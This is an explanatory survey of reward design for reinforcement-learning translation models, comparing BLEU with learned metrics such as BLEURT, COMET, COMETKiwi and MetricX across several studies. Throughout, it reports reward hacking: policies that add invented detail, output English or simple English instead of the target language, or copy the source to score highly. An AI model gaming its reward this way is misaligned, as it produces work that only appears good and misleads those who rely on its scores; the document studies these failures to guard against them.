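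When the reward is the sum of a learned score and BLEU, an exploit raises it only if it gains more on the learned score than it loses on BLEU. Suppose a reward model overrates translations with extra detail, and the policy starts to write "the committee approved the budget on friday after a long and heated debate" when the source mentions no debate. Against the reference "the committee approved the budget on friday", the precisions are 7/13, 6/12, 5/11 and 4/10, so the invented phrase cuts BLEU from 1 to 0.47. Writing "plan" for "budget" lowers BLEU about as much, to 0.49, but a perfect synonym in the same place would lower it equally, so the learned score is needed to separate synonyms from errors. On this view, the two scores have different errors, so a text that one overrates will usually do badly on the other.

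### A reward model with 99.5% accuracy

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran into an exploit close to the one in that example. Most of them work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and they wanted a model that could translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. The videos had no reference translations, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write translations, which they called strong. The weak translations came from the model they meant to improve, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Chat. They then trained a reward model ten times that size on these pairs to score the strong translation above the weak one.

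The learned reward ranked 99.5% of the pairs correctly. During GRPO training, the reward rose steadily and output lengths looked normal. But the translations were worse than those of the same translation model after ordinary supervised training on the same source texts. Some high-scoring translations contained material that was not in the source.

Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the uniformity of the data. One system produced all the strong translations and another produced all the weak ones, so the reward model could tell them apart by each system's style, without assessing whether a translation was correct. Once training changed the translator's style, the reward model was scoring a kind of text that was never labelled as weak in its training data. Accuracy on the original pairs can't detect this problem, which is called distribution shift.

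Their remedy is to keep retraining the reward model. Each round of RIVAL goes as follows:

1. The current translator translates the source texts. The researchers discard the cases where its version is already very similar to the strong one, since there is little to learn from them.
2. The reward model trains to score the strong translations above the current translator's. It also sees some of the translator's outputs from earlier rounds, so that it does not forget old faults.
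3. The translator trains with GRPO on the updated reward model's scores, and the next round begins.

The reward model is trained to widen the gap between the two sets of translations, and the translator is trained to close it. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, train a generator against a discriminator in the same way. *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already combined this method with BLEU, training a translator on both a discriminator's output and sentence-level BLEU. The BLEU objective stays fixed while the discriminator changes along with the translator.

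Retraining improved the subtitle translations in RIVAL's second round but not in its third. GPT-4o scored the translations from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style, using its own translation as a reference. The average score was 3.13 for the starting model, 3.46 after supervised training, and 3.26 after RIVAL's first round. It rose to 3.68 after the second round, then fell to 3.53 after the third. The accuracy score fell from 3.28 to 3.06 in that last round.

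Li and colleagues suspect that there are too many possible translations for a comparison of strong and weak ones to guide the model reliably. The design of the game may also contribute, because the reward model is always trained to score the translator's current output below the strong translation, even when the output is better. As the translator improves, more of these labels are wrong, and the reward model has to separate the two by something other than quality.

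### Predicting BLEU instead of computing it

To make the rounds more stable, Li and colleagues added a second output layer, or head, to the reward model. One head produces the usual score for ranking translations, and the other predicts a translation's BLEU. The prediction uses only the source and the translation, so no reference is needed to score the translator's outputs during GRPO.

The loss for training both heads, as printed in the paper, is

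$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,y^{s}_{\text{BLEU}} - y^{w}_{\text{BLEU}}\right|\,\right]$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1, and with $s$ and $w$ for the strong and the weak translation. This leaves it unclear what the second head learns. If both quantities are actual BLEU scores, the term does not depend on the network and has no effect on training. If both are predictions, the loss is lowest when the head gives the two translations the same score, which would defeat the purpose. The examples in the appendix suggest a more sensible reading, in which the head learns to match each translation's own BLEU. In one of them, the strong translation has a true score of 1 and a predicted score of 0.97, and the weak one has 0.64 and 0.67.

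The strong translation's true score is 1 in every pair because the algorithm compares that text with itself. So for half of its examples, the BLEU head's label only identifies the strong translation, which the ranking already does. The predictions for weak translations can also be well off. In the appendix's other example, the head predicts 0.29 when the true score is 0.11. The average error was 0.19, which is large compared with the differences one would expect between several translations of the same sentence. Li and colleagues do not report how well the head ranks outputs for the same source, which is what matters for GRPO.

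The researchers train a network to predict BLEU even though the formula is exact and quick to compute. Their main reason is that references contain errors and show only one of many good wordings, so the BLEU score of any single translation is noisy. A network trained on thousands of such scores cannot reproduce the noise and should predict something close to the average. The faithful paraphrase "on friday the panel passed the budget" had a smoothed score of 0.32 against its reference. It would score much higher against a reference that began "on friday the panel", and a good predictor would give it a value in between. The researchers also argue that BLEU generalises poorly when used directly, that a shared network saves computation, and that learning two tasks at once makes the network harder to over-optimise.

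These arguments are reasonable, but predicting BLEU gives up much of its appeal, because the formula was supposed to be the fixed part of the reward. Predicted BLEU is another learned score, from the same kind of network that had already overrated bad subtitles. Retraining in each round should limit such errors, as it does for the ranking head. An obvious check would be to train one translator on predicted BLEU and another on the formula, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run with BLEU itself as the reward. Li and colleagues also do not explain how they combine the two heads' scores into one reward.

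### Whether the BLEU head made training more stable

Li and colleagues tested the BLEU head on data from WMT, an annual translation competition that mostly uses news and other formal text. The table gives the results for translation between English and Chinese. The reward did not include COMETKiwi, the metric that compares a translation with its source.

| Training | BLEU, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi | BLEU, Chinese to English | COMETKiwi |
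|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Supervised training | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Ranking head only, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Ranking head only, round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
| Ranking head only, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Both heads, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| Both heads, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
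| Both heads, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

After the last round, the version with the BLEU head scored 9 BLEU points higher than the version without it in translation into Chinese, and nearly 7 higher into English. A reward for BLEU should have about that effect, so the COMETKiwi scores are more informative, since neither version trained on that metric. The version with the BLEU head led by 0.69 COMETKiwi points into Chinese and 0.33 into English. These leads are small, and into Chinese it had trailed after both earlier rounds, but its higher final BLEU scores at least did not come with lower COMETKiwi scores. The version with both heads was also the only one to beat supervised training on both metrics.

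The stability claim is harder to assess, because Li and colleagues saw quality fall in one experiment and tested the BLEU head in another. Quality fell between rounds on the subtitles, where they did not try the BLEU head. They considered BLEU a poor fit for such free translation and had only GPT-4o's texts to compute it from. On the WMT data, where they did try it, COMETKiwi scores rose in every round even without the BLEU head. Only the BLEU score fell, and that can simply reflect freer wording.

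But COMETKiwi might have missed a real decline. On the subtitles, it rose from 66.27 to 66.49 in the same round that the GPT-4o evaluation score fell from 3.68 to 3.53. Li and colleagues did not run the GPT-4o evaluation on the WMT translations, so we can't tell whether the BLEU head prevented a decline that COMETKiwi could not detect or there was no decline to prevent.

If BLEU did restrain the translator, it was doing a job that a KL penalty often does. The objective in the RIVAL paper includes a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, but in the actual runs the penalty was zero. So we do not know whether an ordinary KL penalty would have steadied the ranking reward just as well. The two are not quite equivalent. A KL penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, whereas BLEU pulls the policy towards the references, which is an improvement if the references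 are better than what the model already writes. (Outside the two training directions the comparison looks rather different, and a later section takes that up.)

### Adding the formula directly

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, simply added the BLEU formula to a learned metric. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had no instruction training, and trained them with GRPO on 13,130 sentence pairs between English and Chinese. The model first writes out its reasoning and then its translation, each between markers. An output with the wrong format gets a reward of −3. For an output $y$ with the right format, a source $x$ and a reference $y^*$, the mixed reward is

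$$r = 1 + \text{BLEU}(y, y^*) + \text{COMETKiwi}(x, y)$$

with BLEU rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained a lexical version on BLEU without COMETKiwi and a semantic version on COMETKiwi without BLEU. As in RIVAL, there was no KL penalty. The researchers had found that it kept the model from varying the length of its responses.

They evaluated all three with BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, a learned metric that also sees the reference and that none of the versions trained on. These are the results for the larger model:

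| Reward | BLEU, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | BLEU, Chinese to English | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

The mixed version had slightly higher BLEU than the version trained on BLEU alone. BLEU was also higher with mixing for the smaller model (36.27 against 33.70 into Chinese, and 22.54 against 21.53 into English). This supports mixing, although it shows the learned metric helping BLEU rather than BLEU helping the learned metric. Mixing may raise BLEU because sentence-level BLEU gives little information about how to improve a translation that shares few phrases with the reference, and COMETKiwi provides some of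 what is missing.

Adding BLEU to COMETKiwi improved results on some measures but not others. Feng and colleagues recommend the mixed reward as the best balance. On their average of the three metrics, it beats COMETKiwi alone by 62.25 to 58.17 for translation into Chinese. But BLEU makes up a third of that average, and without it the mixed reward would score lower than COMETKiwi alone. On XCOMET, the COMETKiwi version scored 3 points higher into Chinese and about the same into English. With the smaller model, it scored higher in both directions, by 4.8 and 1.9 points.

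XCOMET is not an independent check either, since it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and probably misses some of the same errors. Training on COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU for translation into Chinese by 8 points from the starting model's score. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a change of style, towards translations that keep the meaning but depart from the reference's wording. Their sample translations fit that interpretation, but a drop this large could also occur if the policy were drifting in a way that neither learned metric detects. The paper has no human evaluation, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

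### When two rewards are summed

Adding BLEU to COMETKiwi with equal weights does not give them equal influence, because only the differences in score within a group matter in GRPO. Suppose the model has written three translations of a sentence, with the following scores.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
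| Advantage, learned score alone | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Advantage, BLEU alone | −1.39 | +0.93 | +0.46 |
| Advantage, sum | −0.71 | +1.41 | −0.71 |

The learned scores are much higher than the BLEU scores, but they don't dominate the sum because they span only 0.20, while the BLEU scores span 0.25. Training on the learned score alone would favour output 1. Training on the sum favours output 2 and makes outputs 1 and 3 less likely by the same amount, even though the learned score ranks output 3 last.

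The same arithmetic is helpful if output 1 scored 0.90 by adding an invented clause, since BLEU's advocates want it to discourage such additions. But output 1 may instead be a good translation worded differently from the reference, in which case BLEU has trained the model to avoid it.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general formula for this. For a large group of outputs, the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

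$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the sum. If the rewards are unrelated to one another, this comes to $\sigma_i/\sigma$, so each one counts in proportion to its spread. Two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. The policy would hardly notice the narrower one.

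The imbalance is worse when the rewards disagree. For the three outputs in the table, the learned score has a variance of 0.0067 and a covariance with BLEU of −0.0067. These sum to zero in the numerator, so the learned score has no correlation with the advantages. BLEU has a correlation of 0.65 with them, although its standard deviation is only about a third larger than the learned score's (0.108 against 0.082).

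Output 1 keeps the highest sum if BLEU is given a weight below 0.4. At a weight of 0.2, for example, the sums are 0.92, 0.87 and 0.76. But no single weight works for every group, because the spread of scores differs between source sentences. Smoothing also changes how much BLEU influences the sum. For the three committee translations A, B and C, the standard deviation of the BLEU scores is 0.11 with add-one smoothing and about twice that, 0.23, without smoothing.

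Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained models to translate into Japanese with the sum of BLEURT and a readability score as the reward. Readability varied more, and plain GRPO raised it while lowering BLEURT. One model ended up writing simple English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula for Japanese rated at 0.99. To prevent this, they standardise each reward separately within the group before adding them. In the example above, this gives outputs 1, 2 and 3 advantages of −0.16, +0.93 and −0.76. Output 2 still has the highest advantage, but output 1 is now well ahead of output 3, in line with the learned score. The drawback is that trivial differences in one reward then count as much as large differences in the other.

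Feng and colleagues do not report how much their two rewards varied within groups, but their results suggest that BLEU influenced training more than COMETKiwi when the two were added. In all four comparisons (two model sizes, two translation directions), the model trained on both rewards gained more BLEU than the model trained only on BLEU, but 70% to 75% as much COMETKiwi as the model trained only on COMETKiwi. This is only weak evidence, because the pattern may partly reflect conflicts between BLEU and COMETKiwi on some sentences.

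### What happened when researchers varied the weight

The best evidence for this view comes from *Better Literary Translation* (2026), in which Lin, Zhu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services trained an 8-billion-parameter model to translate English sentences with metaphors and similes into Chinese. They made their own references using a large language model, which drafted each translation, produced one revision for fluency and another for literary effect, merged the two, and scored the result. This cycle repeated four times on average, and the best version became the reference. They also used the scored drafts to form pairs for training a reward model.

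The model first had supervised training on these references. GRPO then used the reward

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} + 0.05 \cdot \text{BLEU} + r_{\text{format}}$$

in which the reward model's score usually lies between −3 and 3 and BLEU runs from 0 to 100. The weight of 0.05 is therefore less modest than it looks. If two outputs differ by 20 BLEU points, the difference adds a full point to the reward.

Lin and colleagues repeated the training with other weights. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rate the translations of 2,000 test sentences twice, once on a 100-point scale and once with a separate prompt for rating without a reference.

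| Reward | 100-point score | Reference-free score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 65.74 | 72.66 |
| Reward model alone | 64.48 | 69.71 |
| Reward model + 0.01 × BLEU | 66.10 | 71.86 |
| Reward model + 0.05 × BLEU | 67.25 | 73.11 |
| Reward model + 0.1 × BLEU | 66.80 | 73.40 |
| BLEU alone | 65.49 | 72.75 |

Training on the reward model alone made the translations worse than before reinforcement learning, and training on BLEU alone left their quality about the same. Only training on both clearly improved their scores on the 100-point scale, as advocates of an auxiliary BLEU reward would predict. The judge was also a different model from any used in the reward, whereas the metrics in MT-R1-Zero were either part of the reward or closely related to it.

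Adding BLEU to the reward model, at the weight Lin and colleagues chose, raised the reference-free score only half a point above supervised training, while the reward model alone lowered it by almost three points. By that measure, BLEU mostly prevented damage. The runs also had a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the damage without BLEU. A stronger penalty might have been enough, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

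These results call for caution. A language model was the only judge, and although it gave nearly the same average when it scored the same translations again, that check doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Scores at neighbouring weights differ by around one point, which could be within that variation. The references were also unusually favourable to BLEU. Supervised training on them gave a score 8.65 points higher than training on the dataset's original translations, so making a translation more like them usually improved it.

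The reward model in this study ranked 72.5% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 99.5% in RIVAL. The lower accuracy does not mean the model was worse, because its pairs were drafts from a single pipeline and many were almost equally good, whereas the RIVAL pairs came from two different systems. When the drafts differed by at least 3 points on a 5-point scale, the model ranked 96% of pairs correctly. But it was trained on the pipeline's drafts and not on the policy's own outputs, so it was exposed to the same kind of distribution shift.

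Other researchers have recently included an overlap term without testing what it contributes. *CAT-Translate* (Jinnai, 2026) describes small models for translation between Japanese and English, with a reward based on the learned metric MetricX-24. Jinnai found several ways in which a model could exploit this metric. MetricX-24 does not check the language of the output, so a model could get the best score by copying the source. It also ignores most formatting and tolerates added explanations. Jinnai added BLEU with a weight of 0.1 to counter over-optimisation and to reward the right technical terms, after standardising both scores as Ichihara and colleagues had proposed.

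At that weight, BLEU can do little except break near-ties. A lead of two standard deviations on BLEU counts only as much as a lead of 0.2 standard deviations on MetricX-24. A copied source with the best possible MetricX-24 score would usually still win. The reward also has penalties for length and formatting that can cut it to zero, and these probably protect against exploitation more than BLEU does. Jinnai saw no sign of exploitation when reading the outputs during training, but without a run that leaves BLEU out, we can't tell whether BLEU helped prevent it.

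*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mixture used by Google's translation team. The team combined four learned rewards with ChrF, an overlap metric that counts runs of characters instead of words, and doubled the ChrF score to roughly match the scale of the others. ChrF was the only one of the five rewards to use references. Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in the largest model's output than in its predecessor's for seven of ten language pairs. Two pairs were about level, and Japanese to English got worse, mainly because of mistranslated names. The team did not test the model without ChrF, so these results don't show whether ChrF helped.

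Google's Gemini model wrote 128 translations of each text, and the team used MetricX-24 to pick the best as the reference for ChrF. MetricX-24 was also one of the learned rewards. If it overrates some kind of translation, the references are likely to contain that kind too, and ChrF will reward the policy for imitating it. Overlap with a reference is an independent check on a learned reward only if that reward wasn't used to choose the reference.

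There are also ways to keep a learned reward from failing without a reference. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained several reward models on translations between Chinese and English, and used them to train a translator in ten languages. With two of the reward models, the translator began to write English when the task called for another language. With one of these two, which wrote a critique and a score for each output separately, a language-model judge's average score for translation from English into seven European languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2. An overlap term would almost certainly have prevented this, since English text shares hardly any words with, say, a Russian reference. But Yang and colleagues prevented it without references by using a reward model that reads all the outputs in a group together and ranks them, and the judge's average rose to 83.9.

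## The case for metrics trained on human ratings

Even researchers who use BLEU admit that it measures meaning poorly. Some combine it with a learned reward, but others would drop it. They think training on a metric is sound and attribute the early disappointments to the choice of metric. If the aim is translations that people rate highly, they argue, the reward should be a model trained to predict people's ratings.

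Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, add that people judge a translation on several criteria. Someone who combines separate formulas into a reward has to weight them, and ends up asking human annotators anyway. Scialom and colleagues, for example, weighted ROUGE using a regression on human ratings. A model trained on overall ratings can learn the weights from the data, along with whatever else the raters cared about.

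Training a metric on human ratings is difficult because the ratings are scarce and go out of date. A metric trained on ratings of systems from 2015 may be unable to rank the better systems of 2019. This matters in reinforcement learning because the reward has to keep working as the policy improves.

### How BLEURT is built

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, designed their metric around this shortage. They started from BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words. BERT takes the reference and the candidate together and turns the pair into a vector $v$, from which one extra layer computes a rating:

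$$\hat{y} = w \cdot v + b$$

Training adjusts this layer and BERT itself to minimise the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the human rating. For the 2017 WMT metrics competition, which tests how well metrics match human judges, there were only 5,360 rated translations to train on.

Sellam and colleagues therefore added a training stage before the metric was trained on human ratings. They took 1.8 million segments of text from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions. For some, they masked up to 15 words and let BERT fill the gaps, which gives fluent sentences that may differ in meaning from the original. For others, they translated a sentence into another language and back, which mostly gives paraphrases. They also deleted random words from about 30% of these versions to prepare the metric for truncated outputs.

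Nobody had rated these pairs, so nine automatic signals served as labels. Three were BLEU, ROUGE and BERTscore, which matches the words of two texts by comparing the vectors that BERT assigns them. Four measured the probability that one sentence would turn into the other when translated into French or German and back. One gave the probabilities that the original entails the altered version, contradicts it or does neither, and the last recorded which method had produced the alteration. The network learned to predict all nine before it trained on human ratings.

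When the researchers varied the training signals, BERTscore, entailment and the round-trip probabilities improved the final metric's agreement with human judges, while BLEU and ROUGE lowered it. They kept both anyway, in case some future task had ratings that overlap does predict, so the best-known alternative to BLEU was trained partly to predict BLEU.

On the 2017 competition data, BLEURT ordered about 81 of every 100 pairs of translations the same way the judges did, compared with 66 for sentence-level BLEU. (These figures are converted from the published rank correlations of 0.625 and 0.324.) On the noisier ratings from 2019, BLEURT agreed with the judges on 67 pairs in 100 and BLEU on 61. The synthetic stage added little under these ordinary conditions, raising the 2017 figure by about one pair in 100.

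### Tests on better translations and a new kind of text

The synthetic stage mattered much more when the test translations were better than the ones used for training. To create this situation, Sellam and colleagues sorted the 2017 translations into ten equal bins by human rating, from the worst (bin 1) to the best (bin 10). They kept a translation from bin $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{B^{\alpha}} \ \text{for training}, \qquad \frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}} \ \text{for testing}$$

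Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the data unchanged. At 3, about 84% of the training examples come from the worst tenth of translations, and about 84% of the test examples come from the best tenth. Only about 640 of the 5,344 training examples (11.9%) remain.

Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT already agreed with the judges less than BERTscore did when the training data was skewed at $\alpha = 1$, and less than sentence-level BLEU did from $\alpha = 1.5$ upwards. With the synthetic stage, it fell behind these two only at $\alpha = 3$. Every metric, including BLEU, agreed less with the judges as the test translations improved, presumably because good translations are harder to tell apart.

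The new domain was WebNLG, a competition in which programs turn short lists of facts about a building, city or person into sentences. It had human ratings of meaning, grammar and fluency for 4,677 pairs of sentences. BERT trained directly on these ratings needed about a third of them to beat the older metrics on most of the tasks. With training on synthetic data first, 836 rated examples were enough to make it competitive. After further training on translation ratings, but none on WebNLG ratings, BLEURT was about as good as BERTscore on WebNLG.

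These results answer the worry about scarce and dated ratings fairly well. They say less about BLEURT as a reward, because the test outputs came from systems that nobody had trained against it. (Later work found outputs that BLEURT rates highly whatever the reference.)

### Training translators on BLEURT

Shu and colleagues soon tried BLEURT as a reward to see whether it would improve translations or merely teach the model to exploit BERT with meaningless text. They started with ordinary models that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, and further trained two versions of each, one with BLEURT as the reward and one with smoothed BLEU.

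Minimum risk training would have been expensive, since the translator and BLEURT are both large networks and the method computes the translator's probabilities for every candidate. Their alternative, the contrastive-margin loss, uses only two. The translator produces ten candidates for a source sentence, and the reward $R$ picks out the best, $y^+$, and the worst, $y^-$. With $s$ for the score that the translator itself gives to an output, the loss is

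$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\right), \qquad m = \alpha\left(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\right)$$

Suppose BLEURT gives the best candidate 0.6 and the worst −0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The margin $m$ is then 0.08. If the translator scores the best at −0.50 and the worst at −0.45, the loss is 0.13, and training raises the best candidate's score and lowers the worst's until the best leads by 0.08. An earlier version of this loss lowered the score of the translator's top-scoring candidate instead of the worst one. Shu and colleagues found it unstable, because the top-scoring candidate was sometimes good and lowering its score could move a worse candidate to the top.

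The automatic results were as follows.

| Source language | Measure | Before | Trained on smoothed BLEU | Trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | BLEU | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 |
| | BLEURT | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | BLEU | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 |
| | BLEURT | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | BLEU | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 |
| | BLEURT | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | BLEU | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 |
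| | BLEURT | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores in every language. The gain for Japanese was 0.048, a tenth of the standard deviation of scores for single translations (0.48), and the gain for Russian was about a seventh of it. Shu and colleagues describe the gains as large, at 31% for Japanese and 80% for Russian, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. The fall of 8 BLEU points for Japanese is easier to interpret. The new translations differed from the old ones by an average of 12 words or word fragments per sentence, in a collection whose sentences average about 26 words.

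Shu and colleagues attribute the weaker results with smoothed BLEU partly to ties. The ten candidates usually differ in only a few words, and if none of those words match the reference, BLEU gives the candidates the same score, just as it scores "plan" and "funding" alike in place of "budget" in the committee example. If the best and worst candidates tie, the margin is zero and the sentence contributes nothing to training, which happens for many of the sentences in a batch. GRPO has the same problem with tied groups. A learned metric almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score.

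A smoother signal is useful only if small differences in score reflect differences in quality, and sometimes they don't. Shu and colleagues constructed an example with a reference about the basketball player Zach LaVine and two translations that differed only in which wrong surname they gave him. BLEURT scored the two quite differently, while BLEU would correctly have scored them the same. With GRPO, such an accidental difference in score could become a full-sized advantage.

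### What the raters preferred

Shu and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare translations by the German, Russian and Japanese models without knowing which model had written which. Each pair of models was compared 50 times in each language. Three workers judged each comparison, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentages of comparisons won and lost over all three languages, and the rest were ties.

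| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT against no further training | 24 – 22 | 21 – 21 | 23 – 17 |
| Smoothed BLEU against no further training | 26 – 16 | 21 – 17 | 22 – 16 |
| BLEURT against smoothed BLEU | 27 – 23 | 23 – 23 | 25 – 22 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training with BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage, which is how much of the source's information the translation keeps. They also conclude that optimising a reward is worthwhile "if we choose the right metric", and cite earlier doubts about BLEU as a training signal, including those of Wu and colleagues.

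Their own figures don't support this contrast. On adequacy, smoothed BLEU led by 10 points and BLEURT by 2 over a baseline that had no further training. Smoothed BLEU also did better than BLEURT on fluency and equally well on coverage, the criterion on which they call the evidence for BLEURT clear. The first two rows alone favour smoothed BLEU, but the third slightly favours BLEURT. It is hard to see how raters with steady preferences could produce all three results.

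The most likely explanation is noise. Each row is based on about 150 comparisons, so BLEURT's lead on adequacy amounts to roughly three sentences. None of the nine results is significant at the 5% level in a simple sign test. The closest is smoothed BLEU's lead on adequacy, which chance would produce about 8% of the time.

The raters also judged each translation by comparing it with the reference. Looking at the source was optional because few workers could read it. An error in the reference would therefore count against a correct translation, and anything the reference left out would look like an addition. It is unclear which reward this favours. BLEURT was trained on ratings of how good a candidate is relative to a reference, which is close to what these workers judged. But they spent an average of 57 seconds on each job, and a hurried comparison may well favour translations that share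 words with the reference.

Training on BLEURT changed the translations a lot and lowered BLEU in all three languages, but raters did not find the results worse overall. Even for Japanese, where BLEU fell by 8 points, the new translations won 26% of the adequacy comparisons and lost 29%. So a large drop in BLEU need not mean a large drop in quality, and the translator had not simply learned to produce nonsense that scored well on BLEURT. These results are evidence against BLEU as a measure of quality, but they do not show that BLEURT is the better reward.

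A smaller check favours BLEURT more directly. Shu and colleagues picked 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. The improvements came mostly from wording that was closer in meaning to the reference. When the two metrics disagree this strongly, BLEURT is apparently right more often. But the researchers made these judgements themselves, and did not look at cases where BLEU had risen and BLEURT had fallen.

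### COMET and its relatives

The original BLEURT works only for translation into English, because it is built on an English BERT, and it doesn't use the source text. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) addressed both limits. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on many languages, to turn the source, the output and the reference into three separate vectors. One version multiplies and subtracts these vectors element by element to bring out where the output differs from the source and the reference, and a small network predicts a human score from the result.

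Another version learns from pairs, in which people had rated one translation above the other. It adjusts the vectors until the better translation $h^+$ is closer than the worse one $h^-$ to the reference $r$, by at least a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\max\left(0,\ d(r,h^+) - d(r,h^-) + \epsilon\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The full loss adds the same term with the source in place of the reference. This ranking version agreed with human judges more than the larger BLEURT did on five of seven language pairs into English.

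Including the source raised the ranking version's correlation with judges from 0.764 to 0.799 on English to German. The gains were larger into English (0.390 to 0.542 from German), although part of that is an artefact, since the version without the source had no English in its training on human judgements. The source is also useful when the metric serves as a reward. BLEURT can only measure agreement with the reference, so it passes the reference's mistakes on to the translation model, while COMET at least has the information needed to detect them.

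Unlike COMET, COMETKiwi scores translations without a reference. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) combined COMET's design with an existing quality estimation system and trained it to score sentences and mark wrong words. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version that improved the correlation with human judgements by up to 10 points out of 100.

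XCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) scores the sentence and also marks the spans that contain errors, with a severity for each. In "the committee approved the plan on friday", it could mark only "plan" as an error. The training algorithm could then lower the probability of that one word, whereas a sentence-level reward treats all seven words alike.

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) tested this on English–French translation. With the same algorithm and XCOMET's error marks as the reward, moving from one reward per sentence to one per token raised the score on COMET-22, a later COMET model, from 86.1 to 87.2, and BLEU from 45.8 to 46.6. ChrF reportedly fell from 67.6 to 60.1, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in BLEU. The study preferred XCOMET to BLEU as a source of token-level rewards, although XCOMET is slower,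 but it judged quality by COMET-22, a close relative of XCOMET.

### Which learned metrics now serve as rewards

By 2025, metrics from the COMET family and Google's MetricX had become common rewards for translation and had largely replaced BLEURT. R1-T1, a reasoning model for translation, was trained with COMET as its reward. *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET evaluates literary text poorly and so cannot be a general training target. The table lists some other recent reward choices.

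| Work | Learned metric | Takes a reference? | Other parts of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | COMETKiwi | no | BLEU, format |
| *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) | XCOMET | yes | language-model judge, key terms, repetition penalty |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | MetricX-24, AutoMQM | no | ChrF, naturalness judge, general reward model |
| Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes* | MetricX-24 | no | word alignment, language check |
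| Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* | COMETKiwi | no | similarity to the source |

Most of these rewards use the learned metric without a reference. MetricX-24 accepts a reference, but the TranslateGemma team gave it an empty text instead. This matters most for languages with few good references, such as many of the roughly 100 that Liu and colleagues wanted to cover.

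None of these teams relies on one learned metric alone. Tencent's Hunyuan team worried that XCOMET would miss specialised terms, so its reward also measures how many of the reference's key terms appear in the output. This brings back a form of word overlap, but only for the words where exact wording matters most. Liu and colleagues added their checks because they found the same weaknesses in MetricX-24 as Jinnai did, and found that it also doesn't detect omissions.

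Garcia-Estrada and colleagues provide the best evidence in this group that training on a learned metric improves more than the metric's own score. They used GRPO to train two small translation models, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The reward was the average of COMETKiwi and a measure of how similar the output and source were in meaning. On translation from English into 13 languages, overlap with human references rose in every case, by up to 5.03 points on chrF++ (a version of ChrF that also counts words). This is a fairly independent check because the reward contained no overlap term and the training used no references.

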